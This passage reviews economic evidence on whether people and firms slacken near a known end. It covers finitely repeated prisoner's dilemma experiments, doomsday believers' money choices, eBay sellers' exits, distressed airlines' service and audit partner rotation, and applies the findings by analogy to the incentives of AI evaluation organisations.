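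The last two columns are more relevant to a penalty that would fall due after the end. In the last round, when their partners could no longer punish them, practised players cooperated only 3 or 4 per cent of the time, even in the version where almost nine in ten cooperated at the start.

Embrey and colleagues worked out why earlier studies had seemed to conflict. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and cheating, often in the first few rounds. With practice they settle on a simple plan. They cooperate until a chosen round unless the other side cheats first, and cheat from then on. Learning this plan removes a lot of early cheating, so the average first act of cheating can move later even while the chosen round moves earlier. In an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller, the average first act of cheating moved from round 1.5 in the first game to round 5.5 in the twentieth.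 When Embrey and colleagues looked only at pairs that had begun by cooperating, cooperation broke down earlier as players gained experience. In the mild eight-round game, the most common breaking point came about one round earlier for every ten games played.

At that speed, a laboratory session is too short to show how the process ends, so the experimenters fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games. In the mild eight-round game, first-round cooperation stayed above 80 per cent for a very long time, but by the thousandth game round-four cooperation had fallen to 20 per cent, and cooperation was still declining in most rounds. In the other three versions, cooperation soon dropped below 10 per cent. To find out whether the students or the payoffs made the difference, the experimenters gave the simulated students from the mild game the harsh payoffs. Cooperation fell below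 10 per cent in fewer than 50 games.

These results suggest that an AI evaluator with a known closing date would be more careful in its early engagements than the theory predicts, but no more careful in its last ones. How quickly carelessness spread from the last engagements to earlier ones would depend on how much the evaluator could gain from a long run of good relations, compared with what it could save by cutting corners. But the players saw at once whether their partner had cheated, so cheating was riskier for them than it would be for an evaluator.

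### People who never cheat first

Laboratory sessions are short, so Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran their experiment online for a month. They recruited 113 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, to play 20 ten-round games a day on 20 consecutive weekdays in August 2015. Ninety-four finished, earning an average of about $107.

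Players risked little by trying cooperation in this game. Two cooperators got 5 points each per round, two cheaters got 3 each, and a player who cheated a cooperator got 7 and left the other with 1. By the calculation used above, cooperation was worth trying if a player thought that at least 11 per cent of partners were cooperative. More than 80 per cent of players cooperated in the first round on the first day.

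Over the first six days or so, players began to cheat earlier, as in the other experiments. From about the seventh day until the experiment ended on day 20, the distribution of first defections did not change detectably. On average, the players who were willing to cheat first settled on doing so around round eight. Overall cooperation never fell below 84 per cent.

Mao and colleagues attribute the halt to 36 players, almost 40 per cent of the total, who kept cooperating for as long as their partner did, including in round ten. These players earned clearly less than the others on every day after the first. In an exit survey, 33 of the 36 described their strategy this way. Some said they cared about the other player or about fairness, others thought cooperation was sensible over such a long experiment, and a few gave no reason. Thirty years earlier, Selten and Stoecker had also found three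 students who refused on principle ever to cheat first.

Players like these give everyone else a reason to delay cheating. A self-interested player who cheats in round five loses several rounds of cooperation with a partner who might have cooperated to the end. In the study's simulations, cooperation in a population without any such partners unravelled back to round one within 400 games. When they made up 40 per cent of the population, most of the others cheated only in the last three rounds, even after 4,000 games. The tipping point was about 10 per cent.

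Recognising these people in advance is harder, because many other players also looked like committed cooperators on the first day and gave up later. One explained, "I was only being cheated over and over again in the final rounds". A single session would have substantially overestimated the number of people who always cooperate, according to the study. An AI evaluator's early record has the same defect, because its staff may behave well at first and change once they see rivals getting ahead by doing less.

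The conditions of the month-long experiment also favoured cooperation unusually strongly. Players could work out that they were meeting the same people repeatedly, and the payoffs were mild. The researchers do not know how much each feature contributed. The 40 per cent figure comes from one game and one set of players, so there is no reason to expect the same share among AI testers.

Other experiments examine whether doubt about a partner's motives sustains cooperation, as Kreps and Wilson's theory predicts. In another version of Andreoni and Miller's experiment, described by Embrey and colleagues, players had a 50 per cent chance in each game of meeting a computer that began by cooperating and then copied whatever they did. They cooperated more than players who had almost no chance of meeting it. The theory predicts this because the computer acts as a commitment type, which gives players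 a reason to cooperate. But Caleb Cox and colleagues found in 2015 that players cooperated more when they could see their partner's past choices, even though seeing them removes much of the doubt on which the theory relies.

John Kagel and Peter McGee had individuals and teams of two play a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, with teammates agreeing on each move by message. Teams cheated earlier than individuals, and cooperation between them unravelled faster. An evaluation group makes most decisions collectively, so experiments on individuals may overstate how long it would stay careful.

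### A known last round compared with a roll of the dice

If concern for the future restrains people, they should behave better when a game might continue after any round than when it has a fixed end, even if both games last equally long on average. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó 2004), a working paper for a study that appeared in 2005, tested this. In some sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on. In others, the game had a fixed length equal to the random game's average.

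The players cooperated 9 per cent of the time in single-round games, and 38 per cent of the time when each round had a three-in-four chance of being followed by another. In games with a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated less from the first round onwards than in games that ended at random, and in the final round they behaved much as they did in single-round games. With practice, cooperation declined in the fixed-length games and rose in some of those that ended at random.

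Dal Bó also tested whether cooperation depends on how the gain from cheating compares with the expected loss. A player who cheated a cooperator immediately gained 35 points under one set of payoffs and 25 under another. Under both, the player then lost 30 points in each later round because cooperation had ended. With a one-in-two chance of continuing, a cheat could expect one further round on average, so the expected loss was 30 points, which is enough to deter cheating only when the gain is 25. Both players cooperated in fewer than 3 per cent of rounds when the gain was 35 and in almost 19 per cent when it was 25.

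This is the closest these experiments come to testing the diligence condition, and it supports the idea that a modest change in the stakes can start or stop good conduct. But 19 per cent is still low. Most pairs failed to cooperate even where cooperation was worth keeping up, which fits Rasmusen's point that bad conduct is also an equilibrium.

*Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004) describes an experiment that is closer to a market for services. Participants traded for 15 periods, and buyers could not enforce the quality of the work they paid for. When buyers could identify sellers and return to them, many pairs formed long relationships and sellers supplied high effort. Effort dropped in the final period, when sellers no longer had a relationship to lose. An evaluator that developers hire repeatedly is in a similar position, except that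 buyers in the experiment could see exactly how much effort they had received.

In all of these experiments, the end of the game harmed no one. Players lost at most a few dollars and went home with their pay. The experiments can show how people act when a particular partner is about to lose the power to punish them, as when an evaluator's funding runs out, but not how people act when they believe that everyone who might punish them will be gone.

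### Money after Judgement Day

Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, announced that Judgement Day would fall on 21 May 2011, and a small group of Americans believed him. Shortly before that date, the economists Ned Augenblick, Jesse Cunha and colleagues offered his followers a choice between a small amount of real money immediately and a larger amount payable after it (*The Economics of Faith*, 2016). They made the same offers to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a second coming but do not set a date for it.

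Nearly all of Camping's followers preferred $5 immediately to any later sum they were offered, up to $500, while the Adventists were generally willing to wait for modest increases. To turn down $500 for $5, a follower who cared only about the expected value of the money would have to think there was less than a 1 per cent chance of being around to spend the $500.

A fine or a lost contract due after 21 May would hardly deter someone with such beliefs, because losing $500 then would matter as little to them as gaining it. The experiment is persuasive because the choices cost money, and because the comparison group suggests that religious belief in general was not the reason for them. But the sums were small and the sample was unusual. The followers might also have thought it wrong to act as though they doubted the prophecy, so their choices might reflect loyalty as well as belief.

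The study also did not test whether followers would cheat if given the chance. A follower who had no interest in money after the date could still have been honest before it, especially if he expected to face judgement within weeks. Believing the end is near removes the fear of earthly penalties, but some believers may still expect divine ones.

Very few people are as certain as Camping's followers, and a less certain belief has much weaker effects. Someone who believes there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe over the next ten years, spread evenly, puts the risk in any one year at about 2.2 per cent. A penalty due in a year should therefore keep roughly 98 per cent of its deterrent effect, and one due in ten years should keep 80 per cent.

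### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

The Cold War offers evidence about this more ordinary kind of worry. A person who expects to die in a nuclear war has less reason to save for old age, so saving is a reasonable measure of how much people care about the distant future. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), Joel Slemrod compared private saving in the United States after the Second World War with measures of the perceived threat, such as the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' Doomsday Clock, and found that Americans saved less when the threat seemed greater.

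A national time series like this is weak evidence. The perceived threat rose and fell only a few times in those decades, and inflation, interest rates, taxes and military spending changed in the same years. Any of them could have affected saving, and with so few swings we can't separate their effects from the effect of the threat.

Bruce Russett and Slemrod therefore used survey answers from individuals at the end of the Cold War in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993). They found that people whose fear of nuclear war had declined tended to save more. Comparing people at one time avoids the problem of other things changing from year to year. But the people who felt reassured may have differed from the rest in income, education, politics or general optimism, and each of these could affect saving by itself.

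Fear of war can also lead people to save more, since someone who expects a war that wrecks the economy but leaves most people alive has good reason to put money aside. Surveys that ask only about the chance of war group these people with those who expect nobody to survive, so the true effect of expecting the end could be larger than the measured one. The same ambiguity would affect an evaluator's staff, because a tester who fears a miss the market would survive has good reason to protect their reputation, while a tester who fears one that would end the market may not expect to need it.

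Neither study can show that fear of the end would make anyone do worse work. People save for their own old age, but careful testing also protects others, so someone who neglects a pension may still take great care over the safety of strangers.

### Do people who expect AI catastrophe plan less for the future?

Some of the people who worry most about AI have said they do not save for retirement. The Atlantic's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, published in August 2025, reported that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts nothing into his retirement account because he does not expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a related reason. He expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw a pension, if people are still here.

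These are anecdotes about two prominent people whom a journalist had reason to seek out, so they cannot show how common the attitude is. They also don't distinguish between people who stop saving because they expect to be dead and those who stop because they expect machines to make everybody rich. Only the first expectation would weaken a penalty due later. Youth and income matter too, since many people in their twenties and thirties save little for retirement whatever they think about AI.

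A survey could separate these explanations if it asked people for their forecasts of both extinction and abundance, recorded how much they saved, and compared people of similar age and income. Following the same people over several years would be better still, because it would show whether their saving changed when their forecasts did. Even then, the survey would measure only how people treat their own money.

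The two men's conduct at work suggests the opposite. Soares and Hendrycks both run organisations devoted to preventing the catastrophe they fear, and Soares has spent years arguing for a halt to the most advanced AI research. Neither seems to have concluded that present work is unimportant because the future may be short. But they chose this work because of their fears. The harder case is a tester who privately expects the worst, no longer believes that careful work will prevent it, and is close to a deadline.

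## Do firms cut quality when they are close to failure or exit?

Many companies that close leave a record of complaints, delays or accidents from their last months. These records can show whether people with a real business to lose behave as the players in the experiments did near a known end. The records are hard to interpret, because quality can fall before an exit for several reasons. The owner may see the end coming and stop caring about the firm's reputation, which is the last-period problem. Poor quality may have driven customers away and caused the exit (reverse causation). Or the firm may have wanted to keep up its standards but run out of cash.

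The remedy for an AI evaluator would differ in each case. An evaluator that cuts corners because it expects to close would need to have something it could still lose after closing. One that cuts corners because it cannot pay its staff would need money. One that is failing because its careless work drove clients away would need no remedy, since reputation is supposed to have that effect.

### The last 25 sales

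On eBay, buyers can rate each sale as positive, neutral or negative. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, used these ratings to follow sellers through their careers. Between October 2002 and March 2003, they collected data on auctions of four products, chosen because units of each product vary little: a gold coin, a set of silver coins, an IBM laptop and a Beanie Baby bear. They then copied the full rating history of each of the 819 sellers they found. The median seller had 397 positive ratings and one negative. Cabral and Hortaçsu counted neutral ratings as negative because eBay users seemed to read them that way.

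In the first week of January 2004, they checked which sellers had left. They counted 256, of whom 152 had not traded for 45 days and 104 had names eBay no longer recognised. Among sellers who had stopped trading altogether and whose records survived, negative ratings made up an average of 4.38 per cent of the last 25, against 1.61 per cent over their whole careers. That is about one negative rating in the last 25, compared with the 0.4 expected from their career average. One seller had 22,755 positive ratings, and negatives and neutrals made up only 0.6 per cent of her history, but 11 of her last 25 sales (44 per cent) drew a complaint.

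Most departing eBay sellers behaved much better than most laboratory players did in a last round. Even at the end, more than 95 per cent of the sellers' ratings were positive. Some cheated buyers may not have left a rating, since buyers rated only about 41 per cent of the sales that Cabral and Hortaçsu could check, and a buyer who left a negative rating had a 40 per cent chance of receiving one in return. But many sellers probably also stopped selling on eBay without ever deciding which sale would be their last, and a seller who might come back still has a reputation to protect.

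These figures come from the 2006 working paper. The journal version, *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu 2010), also reports that complaints rise just before exit and that sellers with worse reputations are more likely to leave. The estimated effect of a complaint on sales growth changed by one or two percentage points between the versions, so the exit percentages may have changed slightly too.

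### Did the complaints come before the decision to leave?

Complaints can rise just before exit even if sellers try as hard as before, because some may quit straight after a complaint. Suppose that every sale has the same 1.61 per cent chance of drawing one. The last 25 ratings of sellers who quit this way will contain the final complaint plus, on average, 1.61 per cent of the other 24, which comes to about 5.5 per cent. If 70 per cent of departing sellers left this way and the rest left at random moments, the average would be roughly the 4.38 per cent that Cabral and Hortaçsu found. Seventy per cent is a lot, so some of the rise is probably a real change in conduct, but the average alone is not enough to tell how much.

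Complaints drive business away. Among the laptop sellers, weekly sales growth averaged about 7 per cent in the four weeks before the first complaint and about minus 7 per cent in the four weeks after it, and the other products showed similar falls. Worse service might have caused both the complaint and the lost sales, so Cabral and Hortaçsu looked at 41 first complaints that buyers had evidently made by mistake, such as a negative rating with the comment "Good transaction". Growth fell from about 14 per cent to minus 12 per cent after these too. Buyers were reacting to the rating itself, so a seller could lose business, and perhaps give up, because of an undeserved complaint.

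Sellers also seem to take less care once their record is no longer clean. Among the 311 sellers with enough complaints to compare, the first came after an average of 241 rated sales and the next after only 189 more. Cabral and Hortaçsu checked whether buyers had simply become quicker to complain. They found no sign that sellers retaliated more against the first complaint, or that unusually critical buyers had left it. A student who compared pairs of complaints without knowing their order judged the later one nastier only 51 per cent of the time. Cabral and Hortaçsu concluded that the sellers' behaviour had changed. Their explanation resembles that of the chain store that imitates a strong one. An ordinary seller works hard to look like a reliable one while the record is perfect, and has much less to protect after the first complaint. On this account, poor work damages the seller's reputation,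 the damaged reputation leads to more poor work, and the seller eventually leaves.

Cabral and Hortaçsu call an exit "opportunistic" if the share of complaints in the seller's last 25 sales was more than twice the seller's lifetime share. This definition is too broad. A seller with an average record meets it with a single complaint, because one in 25 is 4 per cent, and about a third of such sellers would get at least one by chance. The finding that sellers with more past complaints were more likely to exit opportunistically is therefore weak evidence of planning.

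The seller with 22,755 positive ratings is much better evidence. A steady complaint rate of 0.6 per cent would almost never produce 11 complaints in 25 sales, so something about her selling had changed. She may have decided to keep buyers' money and leave, or she may have accepted payments and then failed to ship because a supplier or a bank had cut her off. The ratings don't include sellers' finances, so they can't show which happened. They also leave out the 104 sellers whose names had vanished. If eBay had expelled many of these for fraud, the true average for departing sellers would be higher than 4.38 per cent, but some may only have changed their names.

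Later evidence from eBay makes it less likely that poor ratings simply force bad sellers out. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2013), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, studied a change that reduced strategic bias in buyers' ratings, which made bad service easier to see. Exits did not increase, and buyers' opinions of sellers improved, especially of those with poor ratings before the change. Klein and colleagues conclude that sellers behaved better because this cost them less than leaving. Sellers who could still recover evidently thought it worthwhile to repair their reputations. An evaluator might also improve under closer scrutiny, provided it expects to stay in business long enough to benefit.

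### Airlines that might go bankrupt

Airlines publish far more about their finances than eBay sellers do, and US regulators record airlines' mishandled bags and flight delays. Researchers can therefore compare the same airline's service when it is financially healthy, close to default and in bankruptcy.

The theory comes from Vojislav Maksimovic and Sheridan Titman (1991). Passengers buy a ticket before they know how well the airline will handle their bags, so an airline can save money on baggage staff now and lose customers only later, when word gets around. If the airline defaults in the meantime, its creditors take over what remains and inherit the loss of customers. The shareholders keep the saving and escape much of the cost. Phillips and Sertsios (2011), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, describe this as an involuntary loan from customers.

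The same logic applies to the diligence condition. With the earlier illustration's figures and d = 0.6, a one-off 8 per cent chance of closing before the next period is enough to make carelessness profitable. If the chance is 60 per cent, the evaluator expects to lose less than half of what it saves by being careless.

Phillips and Sertsios followed 21 US airlines from 1997 to 2008 and estimated each one's chance of defaulting in the next quarter from its debts and the volatility of its share price. Simply comparing these estimates with baggage handling would not show whether default risk affects baggage handling, because an airline that loses bags also loses passengers and may go broke as a result. They needed an instrument, something that affects default risk but has no other connection with baggage handling.

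They chose the share of an airline's assets that creditors could expect to recover in a liquidation. Earlier research had put this at 72 cents per dollar of unpaid customer bills, 55 cents per dollar of inventory and 54 cents per dollar of fixed assets such as aircraft. An airline with more assets to seize can borrow more, so it tends to carry more debt. It has often bought its planes with loans secured on them, and it cannot easily get rid of the planes when demand falls. Decisions made years ago about buying aircraft can therefore push one airline closer to default than another for reasons unrelated to its current service.

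The estimates show that service gets worse when companies are in financial distress and recovers during Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts.

| | Sample average | 60% chance of default next quarter | In Chapter 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandled bags per 1,000 passengers | 5.8 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Average delay of late flights, in minutes | 52 | 65 | 43 |

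The exact figures are not very reliable. Phillips and Sertsios estimated the effects on the inverse of the mishandled-baggage rate and then converted them back. Applying their coefficients directly to a rate of 5.8 gives about 8.7 in distress and about 5.1 in Chapter 11. The journal version of *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* also reports a rise in distress and a fall in Chapter 11.

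A larger worry is that the results depend heavily on the instrument. Without it, the effects of distress on both measures of service were smaller and no longer statistically significant. If airlines that own many aircraft differ from the others in another way that affects service, the estimates will be misleading. Phillips and Sertsios tested one such possibility, that these airlines were growing too fast to keep up their standards, and their results held. They also point out that the same instrument produces opposite effects in distress and in Chapter 11, which would be odd if owning aircraft affected service directly. That is a fair argument, but with only 21 airlines, a few unusual ones could still strongly affect the results. When Phillips and Sertsios repeated the analysis of delays route by route and allowed for the fact that all of an airline's routes share its troubles, the effect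 of distress was no longer significant, and the effect of Chapter 11 was significant only at the weak 10 per cent level.

### Short of cash, or short of a future?

If distress did cause the bad service, it may have done so by leaving the airlines short of cash. Phillips and Sertsios argue that a shortage of cash cannot explain the whole pattern, because the airlines also cut their prices, and a company doesn't need cash to do that. They estimate that an airline with a 60 per cent chance of default charged 28 per cent less than it would have with no such risk.

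This rules out only the simplest version of the cash explanation. An airline that must pay its lenders next month may cut ticket prices and spend less on baggage staff to get cash quickly. Phillips and Sertsios themselves say that distressed airlines cut prices to generate cash. Managers who are desperate for cash would do much the same things as managers who discount the future heavily.

Beech-Nut, an American maker of baby food, was struggling in 1977 when it began buying apple concentrate from a supplier that charged up to 25 per cent less than the market price (Ciliberto and Schenone 2010, *Are the Bankrupt Skies the Friendliest?*). Nestlé bought the company in 1979. In 1980 research scientists suggested that the concentrate was adulterated, but the new management dismissed their concerns and went on buying it. Federal investigators found that the company's "100 percent apple juice" was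 mostly sugar, syrups and other ingredients. Lack of money may explain why the purchases began, but they continued after a rich parent company had taken over. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a rescue doesn't always end the shortcuts a firm took when it was in trouble.

Phillips and Sertsios found that airlines in distress gained market share, partly through lower fares, while their service was getting worse. A struggling AI evaluator could likewise attract more work by offering faster, cheaper tests just as it becomes less careful. A nonprofit evaluator that charges no fee could still take on more work than its staff can handle in order to impress funders before a grant comes up for renewal.

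### Why service might improve in bankruptcy court

Phillips and Sertsios expected airlines to provide better service in Chapter 11 than in distress outside it. A simple reading of the last-period problem would predict even worse service in Chapter 11, because a bankrupt company looks closer to the end than one that is merely in distress. They compared 59 airline-quarters in Chapter 11 with 133 in which an airline was in serious difficulty but still outside it. In those 133 airline-quarters, the average chance of default in the next quarter was 60 per cent.

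Their argument depends on who will own the company's goodwill. Outside court, shareholders run the company and may lose everything in a default, so they have little reason to protect goodwill for the creditors. In Chapter 11, the creditors expect to become the owners by exchanging their old claims for new ones, often shares. The managers usually want to keep their jobs in the reorganised company, and they have to convince a judge that it can survive, which is harder if passengers are leaving. Both groups therefore gain if customers come back. In terms of the diligence condition, distress makes the people in charge likely to lose V, the value of future business, and reorganisation gives it to people who expect to keep it.

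But reorganisation also changes the company's cash position. Lenders must stop collecting while the case lasts, new lenders can be repaid before old ones, and the company can cancel aircraft leases and impose new terms on its workers. Ciliberto and Schenone point out that this frees money that an airline could spend on better service. We would therefore expect baggage handling to improve in Chapter 11 whether managers had started to care about the future or the airline had only stopped paying interest.

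Service after a company leaves bankruptcy court offers a partial test of why it improved during bankruptcy. If managers took more care because the company had a longer future, service should stay good, because the company's prospects are better still once it emerges. If the improvement came from temporary debt relief or the need to impress a judge, it should fade. Ciliberto and Schenone followed six airline bankruptcies between 1997 and 2007, two of them at US Airways, and compared each airline with its own record on the same routes. During Chapter 11, the number of flights at least 15 minutes late fell by 9 per cent and cancellations fell by 8 per cent, after allowing for the smaller number of flights. After the airlines emerged, delays returned to their earlier level and cancellations rose to 3 per cent above theirs. Only the improvement in the fleet lasted, because airlines replaced older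 types of aircraft while under court protection and kept the newer ones.

This counts against the idea that reorganisation permanently lengthens a company's horizon. It isn't decisive, because Ciliberto and Schenone left only the two quarters before each filing out of their pre-bankruptcy baseline. Distress may begin earlier, so the baseline could include months when service was already slipping. Savings that help an airline through bankruptcy can do harm later. US Airways left Chapter 11 for the second time in September 2005. According to Ribbink, Hofer and Dresner (2009), in *Airline Financial Distress and Customer Satisfaction*, its layoffs and pay cuts contributed to a disaster in Philadelphia in February 2007, when a snowstorm stranded thousands of bags.

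An AI evaluator in financial trouble might similarly keep up its standards if an organisation such as another nonprofit or a government institute expected to take over its name and methods. Its staff would then be working for an employer with a future. If its assets were sold off and its staff scattered, only individuals would have reputations left to protect. A judge or new owner would also find careful testing much harder to recognise than careful baggage handling.

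### A study that found the opposite

Ribbink and colleagues found that airlines in financial trouble served their passengers better than healthier airlines did. They studied more than 20 airlines between 1998 and 2006 and measured distress with a version of the Z-score, which combines several ratios from a company's accounts into one number. An airline with finances one standard deviation worse than average mishandled an estimated 4.76 bags per 1,000 passengers, compared with 5.21 for an airline one standard deviation better than average. About 78.3 per cent of the weaker airline's flights were on time, compared with 76.7 per cent of the stronger one's.

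Their explanation is that a successful company sees no need to change, whereas a struggling one has to win customers back. This is economically plausible, because if good service can help the company survive, a threat to its survival raises the reward for good service. The last-period problem arises only when the company is unlikely to survive whatever it does, or when customers will notice the improvement too late to help.

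The study is weaker evidence than its title suggests. Ribbink and colleagues used the previous quarter's finances to predict service, but they had no instrument, and they acknowledge that service may also affect finances. By the usual Z-score cut-off, only 12 of their 428 observations came from healthy airlines, so they were mostly comparing airlines in bad financial shape with airlines in worse shape. The reported results adjust for season and year but apparently not for individual airlines, so the pattern may partly reflect lasting differences between companies rather than changes within a company as it declines.

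Bankruptcy may also explain some of the disagreement. Ribbink and colleagues don't say that they excluded quarters in Chapter 11, and their period covers much of the time that United, US Airways, Delta, Northwest and ATA spent in it. ATA, which had the worst finances in their data, was in Chapter 11 from October 2004 to February 2006. Phillips and Sertsios, and Ciliberto and Schenone, found that airlines improve quality in bankruptcy. If so, counting those quarters as extreme distress would make distress look good for passengers.

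The raw figures behind the two sets of results are fairly close. Phillips and Sertsios found only a small and uncertain decline in service before they applied their instrument, and Ribbink and colleagues found a modest improvement. If the instrument is valid, financial distress does real harm that ordinary comparisons hide. Otherwise, the evidence shows little clear effect on how airlines handle bags. The harmful effect seems somewhat better supported, because Phillips and Sertsios separated distress from bankruptcy and allowed for reverse causation, but the evidence would not support a precise estimate for any other industry.

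### Accidents

Airline accidents are closer than lost bags to the dangers an AI evaluator might miss. Accidents are rare and do serious harm, and a company can skimp on safety for years before one happens. Lost bags are a poor proxy because passengers notice them at once, and an airline can lose thousands without killing anybody.

The research on airline accidents, reviewed by Phillips and Sertsios, is mixed. Nancy Rose found in 1990 that airlines with higher operating margins, a measure of profit on their flying business, had fewer accidents, which fits the idea that companies in financial trouble cut back on safety. Georges Dionne and colleagues objected in 1997 that operating margin is the wrong measure, because an airline that spends too little on safety will look more profitable until it has an accident. They used the airline's debts instead and got mixed results. In 2004 Gregory Noronha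 and Vijay Singal found that airlines with better bond ratings had fewer accidents, but they only compared airlines with one another. A well-run airline is likely to have both sound finances and safe aircraft, even if neither causes the other.

Dionne and colleagues' objection does not account for Rose's result. Skimping on safety would make careless airlines look profitable, which would hide a link between low profits and accidents rather than create one. Reverse causation is harder to dismiss, since an accident can frighten passengers away and reduce profits. A shortage of cash would also produce the same pattern as a short horizon, because inspections and spare parts cost money. Phillips and Sertsios left accidents out of their study because there are too few to analyse, and relied on earlier research showing that airlines with good service also tend to be safe. That makes baggage handling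 a reasonable measure of how well a company is run, but a company that neglects it to save money won't necessarily neglect its engines too. An accident could destroy the company within days, so even shareholders who expect little from the future have some reason to prevent one.

For an evaluator, the objection about profits is the more worrying part of this research. An evaluator that shortens its tests can serve more developers at lower cost, which will improve its finances. Funders who judge it by those finances could think it is stronger than a more thorough evaluator until someone discovers a danger it missed.

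## Do professionals and officials slacken near the end of their careers?

People often know when a job will end, while managers rarely know exactly when their firm will fail. Big accounting firms make partners retire at a set age, some American states bar governors from another term, and many countries require an audit partner to hand over a client after a fixed number of years. Researchers can compare how people work just before such a date with how they work at other times, but when they study a failing firm they have to guess what its managers expected.

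Politicians who cannot be re-elected show the clearest decline in effort. In an experiment, auditors, whose work most resembles an AI evaluator's, planned to do slightly less, but most records of real audits show little sign of slackening.

### Auditors in their last year with a client

An auditor examines a company's accounts and tells investors whether they can rely on them. The company pays the fee, and investors cannot see how thorough the check was, so auditors are in much the same position as AI evaluators. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American rules have limited the accounting firm's partner who leads a listed company's audit to five years in a row, followed by five years away from it. Legislators assumed that a partner who stayed longer would lose independence.

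Under the rule, every partner knows in advance which year with a client will be their last. In 2012 Harvey Pitt, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, said a cynic would expect new partners not to know where the problems are, and partners in their last year or two to stop caring because they know they are losing the client. Supporters of rotation expect departing partners to stay careful, because the next partner will read their files and may find whatever was left undone.

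A partner who rotates off one client keeps the job and the other clients, so the continuation value V falls only by what that client was worth. Rotation is therefore a weaker test of the last-period problem than retirement.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from China. When auditors find a mistake, they ask the client to correct it, which is called an audit adjustment. Outsiders normally see only the final accounts, so they cannot see these adjustments. But Chinese accounting firms must report each client's annual profit before and after the audit to the Ministry of Finance. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used the difference to measure adjustments and found that they were significantly more frequent in the departing partner's final year before compulsory rotation and in the incoming partner's first year. On this measure,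 Chinese partners became stricter in their last year with a client.

A partner who has let an error pass for years may want to correct it before leaving, because a successor will open the file. But successors still found figures to adjust, so departing partners must have left some errors uncorrected, unless their successors simply judged the same figures differently.

Winn (2014), in *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, suggests other explanations. Chinese partners sign audit reports by name, which may make them more careful when a change of partner draws attention to their work. The Ministry of Finance also uses the profit figures to decide which audits to inspect. If partners expect closer inspection of the years around a rotation, they may be responding to the inspectors rather than the successor.

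Winn's remaining objection is that Chinese partners can return to a client after only two years, and up to 46 per cent do, so the final year before rotation is often not a partner's last with the client. This probably strengthens the result. According to *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?*, clients that faced larger adjustments just before the two years were up were more likely to get their former partner back, and returning partners tended to treat those clients more favourably. A partner who hoped to return would therefore have had a reason to go easy on the client in the final year, yet adjustments became more frequent.

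A departing partner also has less to fear from an angry client. Where clients are more likely to drop a tester for finding a problem than for missing one, the prospect of future business encourages leniency, so careful work becomes easier as V shrinks. An AI evaluator on its last job for a developer might report more frankly for the same reason. The Chinese figures are consistent with this explanation, but also with fear of the successor or of the inspectors.

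### Planning for a successor

Winn designed an experiment to separate some of these influences. The participants were 98 practising auditors from three accounting firms, 63 per cent of them partners. Each played a partner with two current clients and one future client, and allocated 1,700 to 1,900 working hours among them. Some were told that they would have to give up the larger client the next year, and that the incoming partner would review their work. The others expected to keep that client. Winn also set a low or high risk that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises American auditors and can impose penalties, would inspect the larger client's audit.

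The larger client had taken 1,440 hours the year before. The table shows how many hours the auditors planned to add or cut, leaving out 13 people who misread the instructions or gave extreme answers.

| Risk of inspection | Keeping the client | Giving up the client next year |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −28 hours | −62 hours |
| High | +41 hours | −7 hours |

On average, auditors about to leave planned 39 fewer hours than those staying, a reduction equal to 2.7 per cent of the previous year's total. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the prospect of a successor's review did not prevent it. The departing auditors moved much of the time to their future client. When Winn asked the auditors, they said that departing partners would work slightly harder than usual, so they either misjudged their profession or were unwilling to admit what they had just planned.

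Inspection had a larger effect, adding about 55 hours for auditors who were leaving and 70 for those who were staying. Winn concludes that it offsets the fall in effort before rotation. This is true in that departing auditors facing a likely inspection planned almost as many hours as the year before, but they still planned 48 fewer than staying auditors who faced the same inspection.

Departing auditors also planned more hours for writing up their work than those who were staying (157 compared with 135), but fewer for planning the audit (204 compared with 227) and for reviewing the financial statements and reporting (220 compared with 250). They may have wanted the file to look good to its next reader, or to make the handover easier. A complete file helps the successor, but the audit it describes may be less thorough. An AI tester who expects a colleague to take over might similarly write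 a fuller report on fewer tests.

Winn also tested whether departing auditors would stand up to the client. In the scenario, the client had probably set aside about $500,000 too little for unpaid bills, and its finance chief opposed any correction. Departing auditors proposed an average correction of $449,000 and the others $438,000, which is no real difference. Most participants seem to have picked the figure that the scenario described as most likely, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

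These were plans for an imaginary client, and in a real audit the rest of the team might make up for a partner's missing hours. The results also became less statistically clear when Winn put the excluded participants back in. But Winn decided at random who was leaving, which does not happen in real audits, so differences in age, ability or clients are unlikely to explain the gap between the groups.

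### What the records of real audits show

Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used non-public PCAOB data to study American audits from 2008 to 2014. They found no evidence that audit quality fell over a partner's five-year term. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2020), the sample covered about 46 per cent of SEC-registered companies and about 85 per cent of the market value of all such companies.

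Audit hours rose after a change of partner and then fell as the partner's term went on. If quality did not fall too, the most likely reason is that the team had become familiar with the client, so hours alone are poor evidence of slackening. The same problem weakens a Korean study by Bae, Kallapur and Rho, which, according to Winn, found that audit hours fell in the three years before an entire accounting firm had to give up a client. Winn adds that Korean clients cannot dismiss a firm for three years after hiring it, so the auditors may have relaxed because their position was secure.

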